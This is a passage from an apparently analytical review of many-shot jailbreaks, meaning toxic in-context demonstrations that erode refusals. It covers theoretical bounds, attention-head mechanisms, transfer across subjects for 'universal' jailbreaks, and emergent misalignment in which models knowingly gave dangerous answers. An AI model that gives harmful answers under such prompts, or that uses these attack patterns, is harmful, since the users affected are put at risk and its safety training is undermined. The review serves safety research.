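|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| 5 | 9.0 | 2.4 | 8.6 | 0.2 |
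| 10 | 8.7 | 5.8 | 5.0 | 4.6 |
| 15 | 5.9 | – | 3.7 | 5.3 |
| 20 | – | – | – | 4.1 |

On AdvBench, Vicuna's rate of harmful responses rose roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations, up to ten. This is the clearest case of proportionality in these results. On HarmBench, Vicuna's rate levelled off after five demonstrations. The other three models' rates did not rise linearly on AdvBench either.

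The theorem that Wei and colleagues prove also implies a curve. In their mixture of harmful and safe ways of responding, λ is the initial weight of the harmful part. The number of toxic demonstrations k is enough to bring the model's risk within ε of the fully harmful level if

k ≥ (1/Δ) · (ln 2 + ln(1/λ) + ln(1/ε))

where Δ describes how strongly each demonstration separates the two ways of responding. With invented values of λ = 0.01 and Δ = 0.5, 16 demonstrations are enough to come within 0.1 of the harmful level and 20 are enough to come within 0.01. The last four close a gap of only 0.09. The theorem gives a sufficient number, so real models may need fewer, but its guarantee approaches a ceiling and does not grow in a straight line.

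The power law that Anil and colleagues found for the negative log-likelihood (NLL) isn't proportional either. If p is the probability of the harmful answer, the effect of a small percentage increase in the number of demonstrations, n, is

(percentage increase in p) / (percentage increase in n) = α · (NLL − K)

Proportionality requires this ratio to equal 1 at every number of demonstrations. But the ratio falls with NLL as demonstrations accumulate, so it can equal 1 at only one point. With the invented values C = 12, α = 0.5 and K = 0, it equals 1 at 36 demonstrations. Going from 1 to 16 demonstrations multiplies the probability by about 8,000, while going from 16 to 256 multiplies it by only 9.5. A researcher who tested only 20 to 60 demonstrations might reasonably call the relationship roughly proportional.

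Sometimes the curve flattens early or turns down. *Unveiling the Misuse Potential of Base Large Language Models via In-Context Learning* (2024) found that risk scores for two Llama-2 models without alignment training levelled off at three demonstrations. The curve rises over only part of the range for Llama-3.1-8B in the tests by Ma and colleagues, and for Qwen2.5-14B in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*.

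### An experiment that could settle the question

No published experiment appears to have tested several levels of toxicity in the demonstrations while keeping their number, length and order the same. Dai and Patel come closest, but they only divided demonstrations into harmful and benign.

Studies with other aims have graded the toxicity or harm of material in a prompt. *Prompt PerturbAItions* (2026) inserted text of varying toxicity at different positions in ordinary test questions. For most models, accuracy fell further as the inserted text became more toxic, and refusals stayed below 2.2%, too few to explain the fall. In open models, even mildly toxic text in the middle of a question lowered accuracy by 6% to 20%. Some of that loss may come from the interruption itself, so a graded experiment needs a non-toxic version of the same length. The study also measured accuracy, which can fall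 without responses becoming less safe.

*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) had clinicians rate the severity of incorrect medical steps in a prompt on five levels, from no harm to death, to find out which levels of error the models repeat. An experiment on demonstrations could use independent ratings in the same way.

Testing for proportionality would mean giving a model the same number of examples at each level of severity, with the same total length, layout and positions. Harmless examples would be the baseline, and a zero-shot prompt would show whether adding examples changes the responses at all. Severity and offensive wording would have to vary separately, because otherwise a reaction to insults would look like a reaction to danger. The subject would also have to stay the same, because the effect of toxic examples may depend on how similar they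 are to the test prompt. *Using In-Context Learning to Improve Dialogue Safety* (2023) found that safe examples worked best when they closely resembled the conversation being tested.

Researchers would need to measure the severity of the responses as well as the compliance rate. A model might comply equally often regardless of how severe the examples are, but still give more dangerous answers after more severe ones. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) used a four-level scale that combines how bad the harm could be with how likely it is, and researchers could rate the responses on a similar scale. Ranks have no fixed distances between them, so raters would also have to estimate amounts of harm to test for proportionality and not just an increase.

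The experiment would be feasible with as many tests as Dai and Patel ran. If 2,808 independent responses at one level give a compliance rate of 30%, the 95% margin of error is about 1.7 percentage points. The true margin would be somewhat wider because each request appears twice.

Suppose the compliance rate is 10% after harmless examples and 50% after the most harmful ones, with three evenly spaced levels of harmfulness between them. Under the looser version of proportionality, the rates at those three levels would be 20%, 30% and 40%. If the model reacted to any harmful example, the rate would jump close to 50% at the first of the three levels, and if it reacted only to extreme examples, the rate would stay near 10% until the last level. The rate could also fall at the highest levels if the most severe examples make an aligned model identify the prompt as an attack.

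## Explanations: inference from evidence, drift and copying

Researchers have proposed several explanations of why toxic demonstrations weaken refusals. One is that the model uses the demonstrations as evidence of how the assistant in the conversation behaves. Another is that reading them shifts the model's internal state much as fine-tuning would. A third attributes the effect to parts of the network that copy from earlier in the prompt.

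### The model as a mixture of two distributions

Wei and colleagues model responses as a mixture of a harmful distribution and a safe one, P = λP_H + (1 − λ)P_S, where λ is the prior weight of the harmful distribution before any demonstrations. If a prompt shows an assistant answering one harmful request after another, P_H is much more likely than P_S to have produced that text. This evidence shifts weight toward P_H, so the model responds as if P_H were also producing the next answer.

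Their theorem rests on three assumptions. First, the two distributions assign the same probability to any given request, so only the responses help tell them apart. Second, under each distribution, the probability of a response depends on the current request and not on the earlier conversation, including any demonstrations. Third, for some Δ greater than zero, every toxic response is more than e^Δ times as probable under P_H as under P_S, and every refusal is more than e^Δ times as probable under P_S as under P_H.

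With these assumptions, the evidence from separate demonstrations multiplies. After k toxic ones, the whole prompt is more than e^(kΔ) times as probable under P_H as under P_S. Wei and colleagues define risk as the expected harmfulness of the response, from 0 to 1, and prove that the model's risk falls short of P_H's by at most (2/λ) · e^(−kΔ). To keep this shortfall within a chosen limit ε, it is enough that

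k ≥ (1/Δ) · (ln 2 + ln(1/λ) + ln(1/ε))

For refusal demonstrations, which bring the risk within ε of the safe level, ln(1/(1 − λ)) replaces ln(1/λ).

With the invented values Δ = 1, λ = 0.001 and ε = 0.1, the three logarithms are 0.69, 6.91 and 2.30. They add up to 9.9, so ten toxic demonstrations are enough. The same calculation for refusal demonstrations gives three. If the prior λ is a thousand times smaller, at 0.000001, an attacker needs seventeen toxic demonstrations, only seven more.

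The table shows how the weight on the harmful distribution, P_H, changes with the number of toxic demonstrations, assuming each one multiplies the odds in favour of P_H by e (about 2.7).

| Toxic demonstrations | λ = 0.001 | λ = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 5 | 13% | 0.01% |
| 7 | 52% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 96% | 2% |
| 14 | 99.9% | 55% |
| 17 | over 99.9% | 96% |

Lowering the prior moves the curve to the right without making it less steep. This fits Anil and colleagues' finding that ordinary safety training raised the number of demonstrations an attacker needed but left the exponent of the power law unchanged.

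The figure of three refusal demonstrations is less meaningful. With λ = 0.001, the model already puts 99.9% of its weight on the safe distribution, so its risk is within 0.001 of the safe level before it reads any refusals. The proof doesn't take this into account. Wei and colleagues point out that their defence experiments also needed only one or two refusal demonstrations, while their attacks needed far more toxic ones. But in most of those defence experiments the refusals had to counteract other kinds of jailbreak, which the theorem doesn't cover, so the results only weakly support it.

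### Testing the assumptions

If every demonstration carried the same amount of evidence, each would multiply the odds of a harmful response by the same factor. As a rough check, the table shows the average factor per demonstration, calculated from Wei and colleagues' attack success rates on AdvBench.

| Demonstrations | Vicuna | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| From 0 to 1 | 8.6 | – |
| From 1 to 5 | 1.8 | – |
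| From 5 to 10 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| From 10 to 15 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| From 15 to 20 | – | 1.0 |

GPT-4's first two entries are missing because its rate was 0% at first, which gives no usable odds. Vicuna's last entry is missing because the demonstrations no longer fit. The factor shrinks in both models. Some of this shrinkage could occur even if the theory were right. P_H may fail on some requests, which would hold the success rate below 100%, and requests with different priors would switch at different points, which would flatten the average curve. Rounding also matters when a rate is as low as 1%. Still, Vicuna's factor drops from 8.6 to 1.8 long before its success rate reaches any ceiling, which suggests that later demonstrations count for less.

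Refusal demonstrations show a similar pattern. When Wei and colleagues put one refusal before ten toxic demonstrations, Vicuna's attack success rate fell from 87% to 59%. A second refusal lowered it only to 56%.

The models also learn much less from each demonstration than the theory predicts. Suppose P_H opens its answer by agreeing to help 90% of the time and P_S does so 1% of the time. That opening is then 90 times as likely under P_H, which alone makes Δ about 4.5, and three demonstrations would be enough with the values of λ and ε used above. But GPT-4 answered only 1% of the AdvBench requests after five demonstrations. A far smaller λ could explain the delay, but then the share answered should have risen sharply once it began to rise, unless the requests had very different priors.

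The assumption that each distribution does not depend on context is the hardest to defend. It implies that a model's refusals look the same whatever comes before them, but Dai and Patel found that Llama-3.1-8B began most of its refusals with the neutral label it had seen in the demonstrations. In the theory's terms, these refusals came from P_S, so P_S had changed with the context.

The same assumption implies that the order of the demonstrations doesn't matter, because multiplying the same factors in any order gives the same product. But three of the four models Dai and Patel tested complied most often when the toxic demonstrations came last.

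The theory would be more realistic if P_H and P_S could adapt to the style and format of the prompt. Demonstrations could still shift the weight between them, but the proof would no longer work, because the evidence from each response would depend on the earlier ones. The bound is therefore best read as an illustration of how evidence can quickly overcome a small prior. Developers can't use it to predict how many demonstrations a real model will withstand.

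### Evidence that counts for less as it accumulates

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, keep the idea of inference but let the evidence grow more slowly than the number of demonstrations. In their model, the probability p that an answer fits some persona, such as a psychopath, follows

log[p / (1 − p)] = b + γ · N^(1−α) + a · m

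Here b is the log of the prior odds, N the number of demonstrations, γ the strength of the evidence, and α the rate at which additional demonstrations lose value. The last term describes activation steering, in which researchers add a vector to the model's internal activations to push the model towards a behaviour. They compute the vector by subtracting the average activations for one set of prompts from those for a contrasting set. The number m is the strength of the steering, and a is how strongly the model reacts to it.

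With α = 0 and no steering, every demonstration adds γ to the log odds, as in the simple mixture. When α is above zero, each demonstration adds less than the one before. Bigelow and colleagues added this discount because earlier studies had found power laws in how models learn from context. It doesn't follow from inference alone, which makes the log odds a straight line in N.

The discount makes a large difference to the point at which the persona becomes more likely than not. Without steering, that happens at

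N* = (−b / γ)^(1/(1−α))

Suppose γ = 1 and the prior is 0.001, so b is about −6.9. The crossover comes at 7 demonstrations with α = 0 and at 48 with α = 0.5. Lowering the prior to 0.000001 raises these numbers to 14 and 191. If evidence has diminishing returns, safety training that lowers the prior therefore protects a model much better than the simple mixture suggests.

To test the equation, Bigelow and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 demonstrations of an assistant answering yes-or-no questions as a particular persona would. They used 1,000 questions for each of five personas, which displayed psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism or a belief that life has no meaning. The probability of an answer that matched the persona rose along an S-shaped curve with the number of demonstrations. Steering the model towards the persona shifted the curve to the left, so the model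 needed fewer demonstrations, and steering it away shifted the curve to the right.

The researchers fitted the equation to part of the data and used it to predict the rest. The average correlation between predicted and measured values was 0.98 for probabilities and 0.97 for crossover points. The results were similar for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, although the correlation for Qwen's crossover points was lower, at 0.91. The equation also fitted Llama-3.1-70B, which began to adopt the personas after only a few demonstrations.

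These correlations are weaker evidence of predictive power than they look. The researchers fitted the equation to some steering strengths and tested it on others, but the fitting data included every persona and the full range of demonstration counts. This did not test whether the equation could predict the effect of 128 demonstrations from the effect of 10. They also fitted averages over many prompts, which hide variation between individual responses. The pattern failed under very strong steering, where the models' answers drifted towards chance.

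The test also used yes-or-no questions rather than harmful requests. The experiment supports the idea that demonstrations shift a model between ways of behaving, but it doesn't establish the values of b, γ or α for dangerous requests.

*Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence from a setting closer to safety training. Its law, like the belief equation, has separate terms for the prior and for how efficiently the model learns from examples. The researchers used supervised fine-tuning or DPO to suppress a behaviour that models already had, then tried to bring it back with demonstrations. The law accurately predicted when the behaviour would return, both in these controlled experiments and in real instruction-trained models given many-shot attacks. In tests on GPT-2 models, it was as accurate as existing scaling laws. It is therefore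 a credible description of the curves, but equal accuracy can't show that models perform this kind of inference.

### Demonstrations as implicit fine-tuning

*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* explains the effect through the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that represent the text inside the network. According to this account, a prompt full of toxic demonstrations acts like temporary fine-tuning on them, moving the hidden state of a harmful request away from the region where the model refuses.

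The researchers first gave Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B harmful and harmless prompts on their own. They fitted a two-dimensional map to the hidden states using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. Harmful and harmless prompts fell in different regions of the map. The researchers then placed the same harmful request after 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 toxic demonstrations and plotted the hidden state at the last token.

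After one demonstration, the points lay among the harmful prompts. Each increase in the number of demonstrations moved the centre of the cluster towards the harmless prompts, and after 16 the whole cluster was on the harmless side. The same happened in both models.

Some of the movement on the map, however, could come from the prompts' added length or their format. The researchers built the map from standalone prompts but used it on prompts with a long conversation before the request. The plotted experiment used only toxic demonstrations. Benign ones of the same length would be a good control, since they should leave the request on the harmful side if the drift depends on toxic content.

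The mathematical argument for calling the drift "fine-tuning" has two steps. The first concerns a single layer of the network. Let a be the vector that the attention part of the layer produces for the request alone, δ the change that the demonstrations make to it, and W the weights that process it next. Then

W(a + δ) = W′a, where W′ = W + (Wδ)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

In other words, given the demonstrations and the request, the layer produces exactly the output that a layer with slightly different weights would produce given the request alone. Multiplying out the right-hand side confirms this, because aᵀa / ‖a‖² = 1. However, the identity holds for any text before the request, including a recipe, so it doesn't show that toxic demonstrations change the effective weights in the same direction as training on toxic data.

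The second step is supposed to supply that direction. It gives the shift in the request's hidden state, Z(x), as approximately

ΔZ(x) ≈ −(η/N) · Σᵢ ∇Z(x) · ∇Lᵢ

where N is the number of demonstrations, Lᵢ the negative log-likelihood of the i-th toxic answer, and η the size of the imagined training step. The symbol ∇ stands for the rate of change with respect to the model's weights. Each term is the effect on the request of training a little on one demonstration.

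The paper obtains this formula by defining the hidden state in context as the state after such a training step, then simplifying. The derivation therefore assumes the likeness to fine-tuning, which the paper presents as a result. The formula also divides by N, so if all the demonstrations push in roughly the same direction, the shift is the same size after one demonstration as after 16, unless η grows with N. The equation as written therefore doesn't produce the growing drift it is meant to explain.

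A more convincing test would be to fine-tune a copy of the model on the same demonstrations and compare its shift with the shift the prompt causes. The paper describes the argument as an approximation that leaves out details of the network, of how the model picks its words, and of its alignment training.

Some of its attack results also don't fit a steadily accumulating drift. Between 32 and 256 toxic demonstrations, Qwen2.5-7B's attack success rate kept rising, but Llama-3.1-8B's peaked at 64. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 reached only 10.7% and 12.1% with 256 demonstrations.

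For comparison, *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) fine-tuned four models on 50, 100 or 200 examples, of which 0% to 100% were harmful. The researchers measured how far the weights had moved in a direction associated with harmful training. Quadrupling the dataset at the same harmful share barely changed this measure. Raising the harmful share while keeping the number of harmful examples fixed increased it every time.

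With prompts, by contrast, going from a few demonstrations to hundreds can have a large effect even when all of them are toxic. The comparison isn't exact, because every training run had 100 steps, so a larger dataset added variety but no more training. If prompting works like fine-tuning, each further demonstration would be an additional step.

### Attention heads that copy false examples

In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) looked for the parts of a network that imitate bad examples. They used examples with false answers rather than harmful ones. Each prompt contained up to 40 demonstrations that consistently mislabelled texts, for instance by labelling every positive review as negative. They tested 11 models on 14 datasets covering tasks such as sentiment and hate speech detection.

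False demonstrations lowered accuracy, and confusion alone doesn't explain the errors. On tasks with more than two categories, GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, increasingly chose the wrong label that the demonstrations had taught. After 40 demonstrations, it chose that label about twice as often as at the start.

The researchers then obtained the model's provisional answer after each layer by taking that layer's hidden states and applying the final step that turns hidden states into words. In the early layers, accuracy was similar with correct and false demonstrations. It diverged sharply at what Halawi and colleagues call a critical layer, which in GPT-J lay between layers 13 and 14 for all but two datasets. Accuracy with false demonstrations then declined, so on nearly every dataset, stopping GPT-J after layer 16 gave better answers than running the whole network.

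Attention heads, which pass information between positions in the text, caused most of this decline in GPT-J. Switching off the heads in its later layers raised accuracy after false demonstrations from 37.4% to 47.6%, while switching off the other main components of those layers raised it only to 38.0%. The result was weaker in GPT-2 XL and absent in GPT-NeoX, where accuracy fell slightly without the late heads.

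Halawi and colleagues searched the late layers for "false induction heads", which attend from the new text to demonstrations of the same category and make the label found there more likely. They used a toy task about plants, sports and animals to pick the five strongest in GPT-J, about 1% of its heads. Removing these five closed an average of 38.9% of the accuracy gap between correct and false demonstrations across the 14 real datasets. Removing five random heads had hardly any effect.

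This is stronger evidence of a cause than the drift map, because the researchers changed the network and saw the behaviour change. They also identified the heads using a task unrelated to those on which removing them helped. But removing the heads left more than 60% of the gap. When only half the demonstrations had false labels, it closed 15.1% of the gap.

It is uncertain whether the same heads matter for harmful requests. In a classification task, the model can copy its whole answer from the prompt. The demonstrations don't contain the answer to a new harmful request, so a head could copy an agreeable opening, or perhaps a more abstract signal that the assistant complies, but the model would have to compose the rest. Halawi and colleagues also worked mainly with pretrained models. Toxic demonstrations conflict with an aligned model's training to refuse, rather than with its knowledge of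 the correct answer, as false labels do.

### Predictions about number, order and benign examples

The accounts overlap, and none includes a full set of predictions for mixed prompts. The table shows what each implies if we take its equations or mechanism literally.

| Account | More toxic demonstrations | Changing the order | Adding benign demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple mixture | Log odds rise by equal steps | No effect | No effect if both distributions answer harmless requests alike |
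| Belief with diminishing returns | Log odds rise by shrinking steps | No effect | Fewer harmful responses if they count as evidence of a harmless assistant |
| Implicit fine-tuning | Drift adds up | No effect in the simplified formula | Depends on the direction in which they move the hidden state |
| Copying heads | More examples to copy | Not specified | Less copying if the heads attend to them |

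The evidence favours diminishing returns from additional examples over equal gains from each one. The shrinking factors for Vicuna and GPT-4 support this, as does the power law that Anil and colleagues measured. These results can't distinguish the belief equation from the copying account, because more examples may add little once attention heads already find plenty of matches.

GPT-OSS-20B's compliance rate stayed low even after 128 toxic demonstrations, probably because the demonstrations carry little weight with this model, which means a small γ in the belief equation. Low prior odds alone are a far less plausible explanation, because they would have to be below about 10⁻⁵⁵ to keep the harmful response unlikely if each demonstration multiplied the odds by e. Under the copying account, the heads may not copy from toxic examples, or a refusal may override whatever they copy.

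The results on order count against all three accounts that simply add up the demonstrations. Giving recent demonstrations more weight could fix these accounts, but only if most of the extra weight goes to the last few. A gradual decline with distance wouldn't be enough, because Dai and Patel found almost the same compliance whether the toxic demonstrations came first or in the middle. Implicit fine-tuning may need the least change, because in its layer-by-layer version each update acts on model weights that earlier updates have already changed. In the defence based on this account, a refusal example also works much better at the end of the prompt than at the start.

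Benign demonstrations provide the sharpest test of these explanations, and their effect differed between models. They had no detectable effect on OLMo-3.1-32B, as the simple mixture implies. They strengthened refusals in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-31B, which fits the belief account if an ordinary helpful exchange is evidence of a helpful and harmless assistant. Each exchange would be very weak evidence, since 31 benign demonstrations halved Gemma's odds of compliance, an average reduction of about 2% per demonstration.

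The comparison with fine-tuning suggests instead that benign demonstrations should weaken refusals, because Qi and colleagues found that training on harmless data can do so. Benign demonstrations did weaken refusals in OLMo after supervised fine-tuning, and very slightly in GPT-OSS-20B, but not in Llama or Gemma. However, *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* found that a lower share of harmful examples left a weaker trace, which resembles the dilution in Llama and Gemma. The comparison can fit either result, so it doesn't explain why a particular model shows one of them.

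OLMo's change during DPO is a problem for every theory. The same kind of prompt amplified compliance before DPO but had no clear effect afterward. Each theory can describe this change by adjusting a quantity, such as how much evidence a benign answer carries, but none predicts which quantity preference optimization will alter.

The accounts may also be partly compatible, because they describe different parts of the process. The belief equation relates the prompt to the response, the drift map shows the hidden states in between, and the work on attention heads identifies components that could move those states. Bigelow and colleagues already connect the first two, since in their equation moving the hidden state a fixed distance adds a fixed amount to the log odds. If toxic demonstrations move the hidden state in the same way, the drift should slow as they accumulate, at the rate given by N^(1−α).

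Researchers could check this by measuring the drift and the compliance rate in the same model as the number of demonstrations rises from one to several hundred, with toxic and benign examples in different orders. Removing the attention heads suspected of copying during the same tests would show whether copying causes the drift. If the hidden state moved just as far without those heads, copying would explain little about how the model responds to harmful requests.

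## How far the effect spreads beyond the subject of the examples

Toxic examples can lead some models to give harmful answers even to harmless questions about other subjects, though usually at lower rates than for requests on the same subject. Researchers have tested this with final requests ranging from the same subject as the examples to harmless questions about something else. If a model only copied text from the examples, they would mainly affect similar requests, but they could change its answers to any question if it treated them as evidence about the assistant's character.

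### The same subject

Developers can train a model to refuse harmless tasks as well as harmful ones, so a forbidden task need not be toxic. For example, a model might be trained not to say whether a film review is positive. If demonstrations of that task made the model classify reviews again, they would have undone a refusal without any harmful content.

Unlearning, which trains a model to forget particular knowledge, is a rough parallel. *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) tested a model trained to forget the Harry Potter books. Adding the first few lines of the first book, or short summaries, to the prompt increased the model's familiarity with material that the added text didn't contain.

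*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) found no such recovery in Yi-6B, an open model. Unlearning had lowered the model's score on the removed material from 78.90 to 0.00. Five demonstrations raised it only to 0.01, but further training restored it to 78.21.

Perhaps the first model had only suppressed its knowledge, while the second could no longer use it unless its weights were changed. Refusal training probably resembles the first case, because a model that refuses a request usually keeps the ability to answer it. But neither experiment involved refusals, and the Harry Potter test used passages of text rather than demonstrations, so both are weak evidence about forbidden tasks.

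### Other harmful subjects

Anil and colleagues also tested demonstrations that differed in subject from the final request, which asked for help with deception. When all the demonstrations were about discrimination, the attack failed. When they came from every harmful category except deception, the attack worked about as well as it did with examples of deception.

The discrimination examples did work on other requests about discrimination, where 128 demonstrations led Claude 2.0 to give harmful responses 64.5% of the time. The model seems to have learned nothing broader than its examples. An assistant that answers only questions about discrimination could have a single prejudice, but one that also answers questions about violence and illegal goods will probably answer anything. This fits the view that models use demonstrations as evidence. However, the varied set may also have contained requests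 more similar to deception, so variety may not fully explain the result.

Anil and colleagues repeated the test with each of their four categories as the target and the other three as the source of demonstrations. The mismatch weakened the attack in most categories, so the full recovery for deception was not typical. Harmful responses still increased steadily with the number of demonstrations. They suggest that a long and varied enough prompt could work as a "universal" jailbreak, but their results support only the weaker claim that varied examples have some effect on subjects they don't cover.

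The few-shot results of Wei and colleagues are consistent with this, since their demonstrations from AdvBench, which covers many kinds of harm, also worked on HarmBench.

### Other kinds of fault

In an early study of faults other than answering harmful requests, *How Trustworthy are Open-Source LLMs?*, Mo, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested 19 versions of open models from five series, including Llama 2 and Mistral, on eight aspects of trustworthiness. For each aspect, they wrote a demonstration in which an assistant shows the corresponding fault. The table gives the average result across the 19 versions, on a scale from 0 to 1.

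| Aspect | What the researchers measured | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Toxicity score of the model's text | 0.635 |
| Stereotypes | Agreement with a stereotype | 0.999 |
| Ethics | Judging an immoral act "not wrong" | 0.962 |
| Hallucination | Choosing the false one of two answers | 0.513 |
| Fairness | Wrong predictions of income for people who don't fit a gender stereotype | 0.597 |
| Sycophancy | Agreement with a wrong sum | 0.999 |
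| Privacy | Repeating personal details from the prompt | 0.998 |
| Robustness | Wrong answers about whether one sentence follows from another | 0.968 |

Some of these averages are less alarming than they look. A model would score 0.5 for hallucination by choosing between the two answers at random, and 0.5 for fairness by predicting the same income for everyone. The details requested in the privacy test were already in the prompt.

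The demonstrations were also only part of the attack. The prompts included scripted thoughts for the assistant that encouraged the fault, and those in the toxicity test explicitly allowed the model to be rude. The study didn't test a version without the demonstrations, so the rates can't show how much the examples contributed. Because every aspect had its own demonstration, the study shows how many kinds of fault such prompts can produce, but not whether an example of one fault leads the model to produce others.

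Mo and colleagues found that larger base models were more vulnerable on average. Further training raised average vulnerability for Falcon and Mistral, where it mainly taught the models to follow instructions, and lowered it for MPT and Llama 2, where it included safety training. All of these models date from 2023 or earlier, so the measured rates are mainly of historical interest.

### Harmless questions on unrelated subjects

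The effect would spread farthest if bad examples on one subject led a model to give harmful answers to harmless questions about another. Researchers first found this kind of spread, which they call emergent misalignment, in fine-tuning. A model trained on a narrow set of bad answers, such as insecure computer code, may begin to give harmful or misleading answers to ordinary questions. *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning* (Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues, 2026) tests whether examples in a prompt can have the same effect without changing the model's weights.

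The experiments used 11 models from four families: Gemini from Google, Grok from xAI, Kimi K2 from Moonshot AI and Qwen3 from Alibaba. Each prompt contained 16 examples from one narrow dataset of bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. In every example, a user asks a harmless question and the assistant gives a bad answer, so these are not toxic demonstrations.

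The prompt ended with one of 48 open-ended questions, such as how to cure a hangover or whether humans should control AI. The researchers left out questions close to the subject of the examples, so a model that had read bad medical advice was not asked about overdoses or chest pain. In another condition, the examples came from TruthfulQA, a set of questions with common false beliefs as answers. They removed 20 of its questions to avoid directly harmful examples.

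GPT-4o rated each response from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. The researchers discarded responses that scored below 50 for coherence and counted the rest as misaligned if they scored below 30 for alignment. The table shows the share of misaligned responses. A dash means they didn't test the model in that condition.

| Model | After bad advice | After false beliefs |
|---|---|---|
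| Gemini 3 Pro | 21.4% | 24.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12.5% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.5% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.9% | – |
| Grok 4 | 6.4% | 7.7% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 6.4% | 4.5% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 1.6% | 3.8% |
| Qwen3 Max | 1.1% | 1.3% |
| Kimi K2 0905 | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B Thinking | 0.0% | 4.5% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B Instruct | 0.0% | 0.0% |

When the prompt contained no examples, the judge labelled only one response as misaligned. It was Gemini 3 Pro's answer to a question about how to keep a neighbour off a lawn, and the researchers read it and found its suggestions unfriendly but legal. The examples therefore caused nearly all of the misaligned responses in the table.

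Examples of insecure code had no such effect on any of the four Gemini and Qwen models that Afonin and colleagues tested, even with 64 examples. They suspect the code differed too much in form from the questions, which called for ordinary prose. Given the code examples, Qwen3 Max answered a question about a hangover with a computer program.

### Misaligned answers and harmful answers

The judge labels two kinds of answer as misaligned. Some give advice that could injure a person who followed it, for example by playing down the symptoms of an allergic reaction. Others express an alarming opinion, such as that people serve algorithms. Neither kind helps a user commit a crime, and the models had no harmful request to refuse, so a misalignment rate of 20% is not comparable with an attack success rate of 20%.

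The judge, GPT-4o, probably missed some misaligned answers. Two of the researchers labelled 136 responses from Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-4o's labels matched one researcher's on 93% of them, missing nine misaligned responses and wrongly flagging none. They matched the other's on 91%, missing eleven and wrongly flagging one.

### Number, share and kind of bad examples

When Afonin and colleagues raised the number of false beliefs in the prompt from 2 to 32, misaligned answers became more common in both Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2 Thinking. The increase was steeper in Gemini, which gave some misaligned answers after only two examples. But *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that in the closely related Gemini 3.1 Pro, risky financial advice had the strongest effect at two to eight examples. The effect weakened in longer prompts as the model refused more often.

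Afonin and colleagues also mixed false answers with true ones. The table shows how the rate of misaligned responses changed with the share of false answers.

| Share of false answers | Gemini 3 Pro | Grok 4 | Qwen3 Next 80B Thinking | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| 25% | 1.6% | 1.3% | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 1.6% | 2.5% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| 75% | 7.9% | 6.4% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
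| 100% | 24.2% | 7.7% | 4.5% | 3.8% |

In Grok 4, doubling the share of false answers roughly doubles the rate when the share is low, but the rates there are so low that chance could account for much of this pattern. In Gemini 3 Pro, the rate is about 15 times as high when all the answers are false as when half of them are. Making half the answers true therefore lowers Gemini's rate far more than a proportional relationship would predict.

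In all four models, false answers about conspiracies led to more misaligned responses than bad advice did, although bad advice is more dangerous. The rates were 32.6% versus 21.4% in Gemini 3 Pro and 12.7% versus 6.4% in Grok 4. Logical errors had the smallest effect in three of the models. The researchers call this evidence tentative because the categories overlap, but it does not support the idea that more dangerous examples have a larger effect.

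### Model size and reasoning

Larger models were often more susceptible. Afonin and colleagues made nine comparisons between a smaller and a larger model from the same family. The larger model had a higher rate in five and a lower rate in one. The other three counted as ties because the 95% confidence intervals overlapped.

The evidence that size has an effect is weaker than this count suggests. Three of the five comparisons are between Qwen3 Max, which gave misaligned responses about 1% of the time, and smaller models that gave none. The method gives the smaller models a confidence interval of zero width, so almost any rate above zero counts as higher. The other two comparisons are between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, whose exact sizes are not public and which may differ in other ways. The results do show that being larger does not reliably protect a model.

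Explicit reasoning did not help either. When the researchers switched it on, the rate after false beliefs went from 1.8% to 4.5% in Grok 4.1 Fast and from 12.8% to 15.9% in Gemini 3 Flash, though the confidence intervals overlapped in both cases. The reasoning versions of Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Next also had higher rates than the ordinary versions after false beliefs, but the rates did not differ significantly after bad advice.

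### The conflict between safety and context

Afonin and colleagues read 264 reasoning traces from misaligned responses and found that 67% contained the word "harm", "dangerous" or "reckless". In some, the model identified its planned answer as dangerous but gave it anyway because a warning would have broken the pattern of the examples. This counts against the idea that the examples simply change what the model classes as harmful. However, the word count can't show whether "reckless" referred to the answer or to the examples.

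They hypothesize that training gives a model two aims, to respond safely and to follow the patterns in its context, and that bad examples bring these aims into conflict. If so, telling the model which aim comes first should change the result. They tested this by adding a short instruction to prompts containing 16 false beliefs.

| Model | No instruction | Safety first | Context first |
|---|---|---|---|
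| Gemini 3 Pro | 24.2% | 1.2% | 41.2% |
| Grok 4 | 7.7% | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 3.8% | 0.0% | 7.5% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B Thinking | 3.4% | 0.0% | 15.1% |

Instructions to prioritize safety lowered the rate of harmful output in all four models, while instructions to prioritize context raised it in three and had practically no effect on Grok 4. The paper gives Qwen's rate without an instruction as 3.4% in this comparison and 4.5% elsewhere, but the instructions made a clear difference either way.

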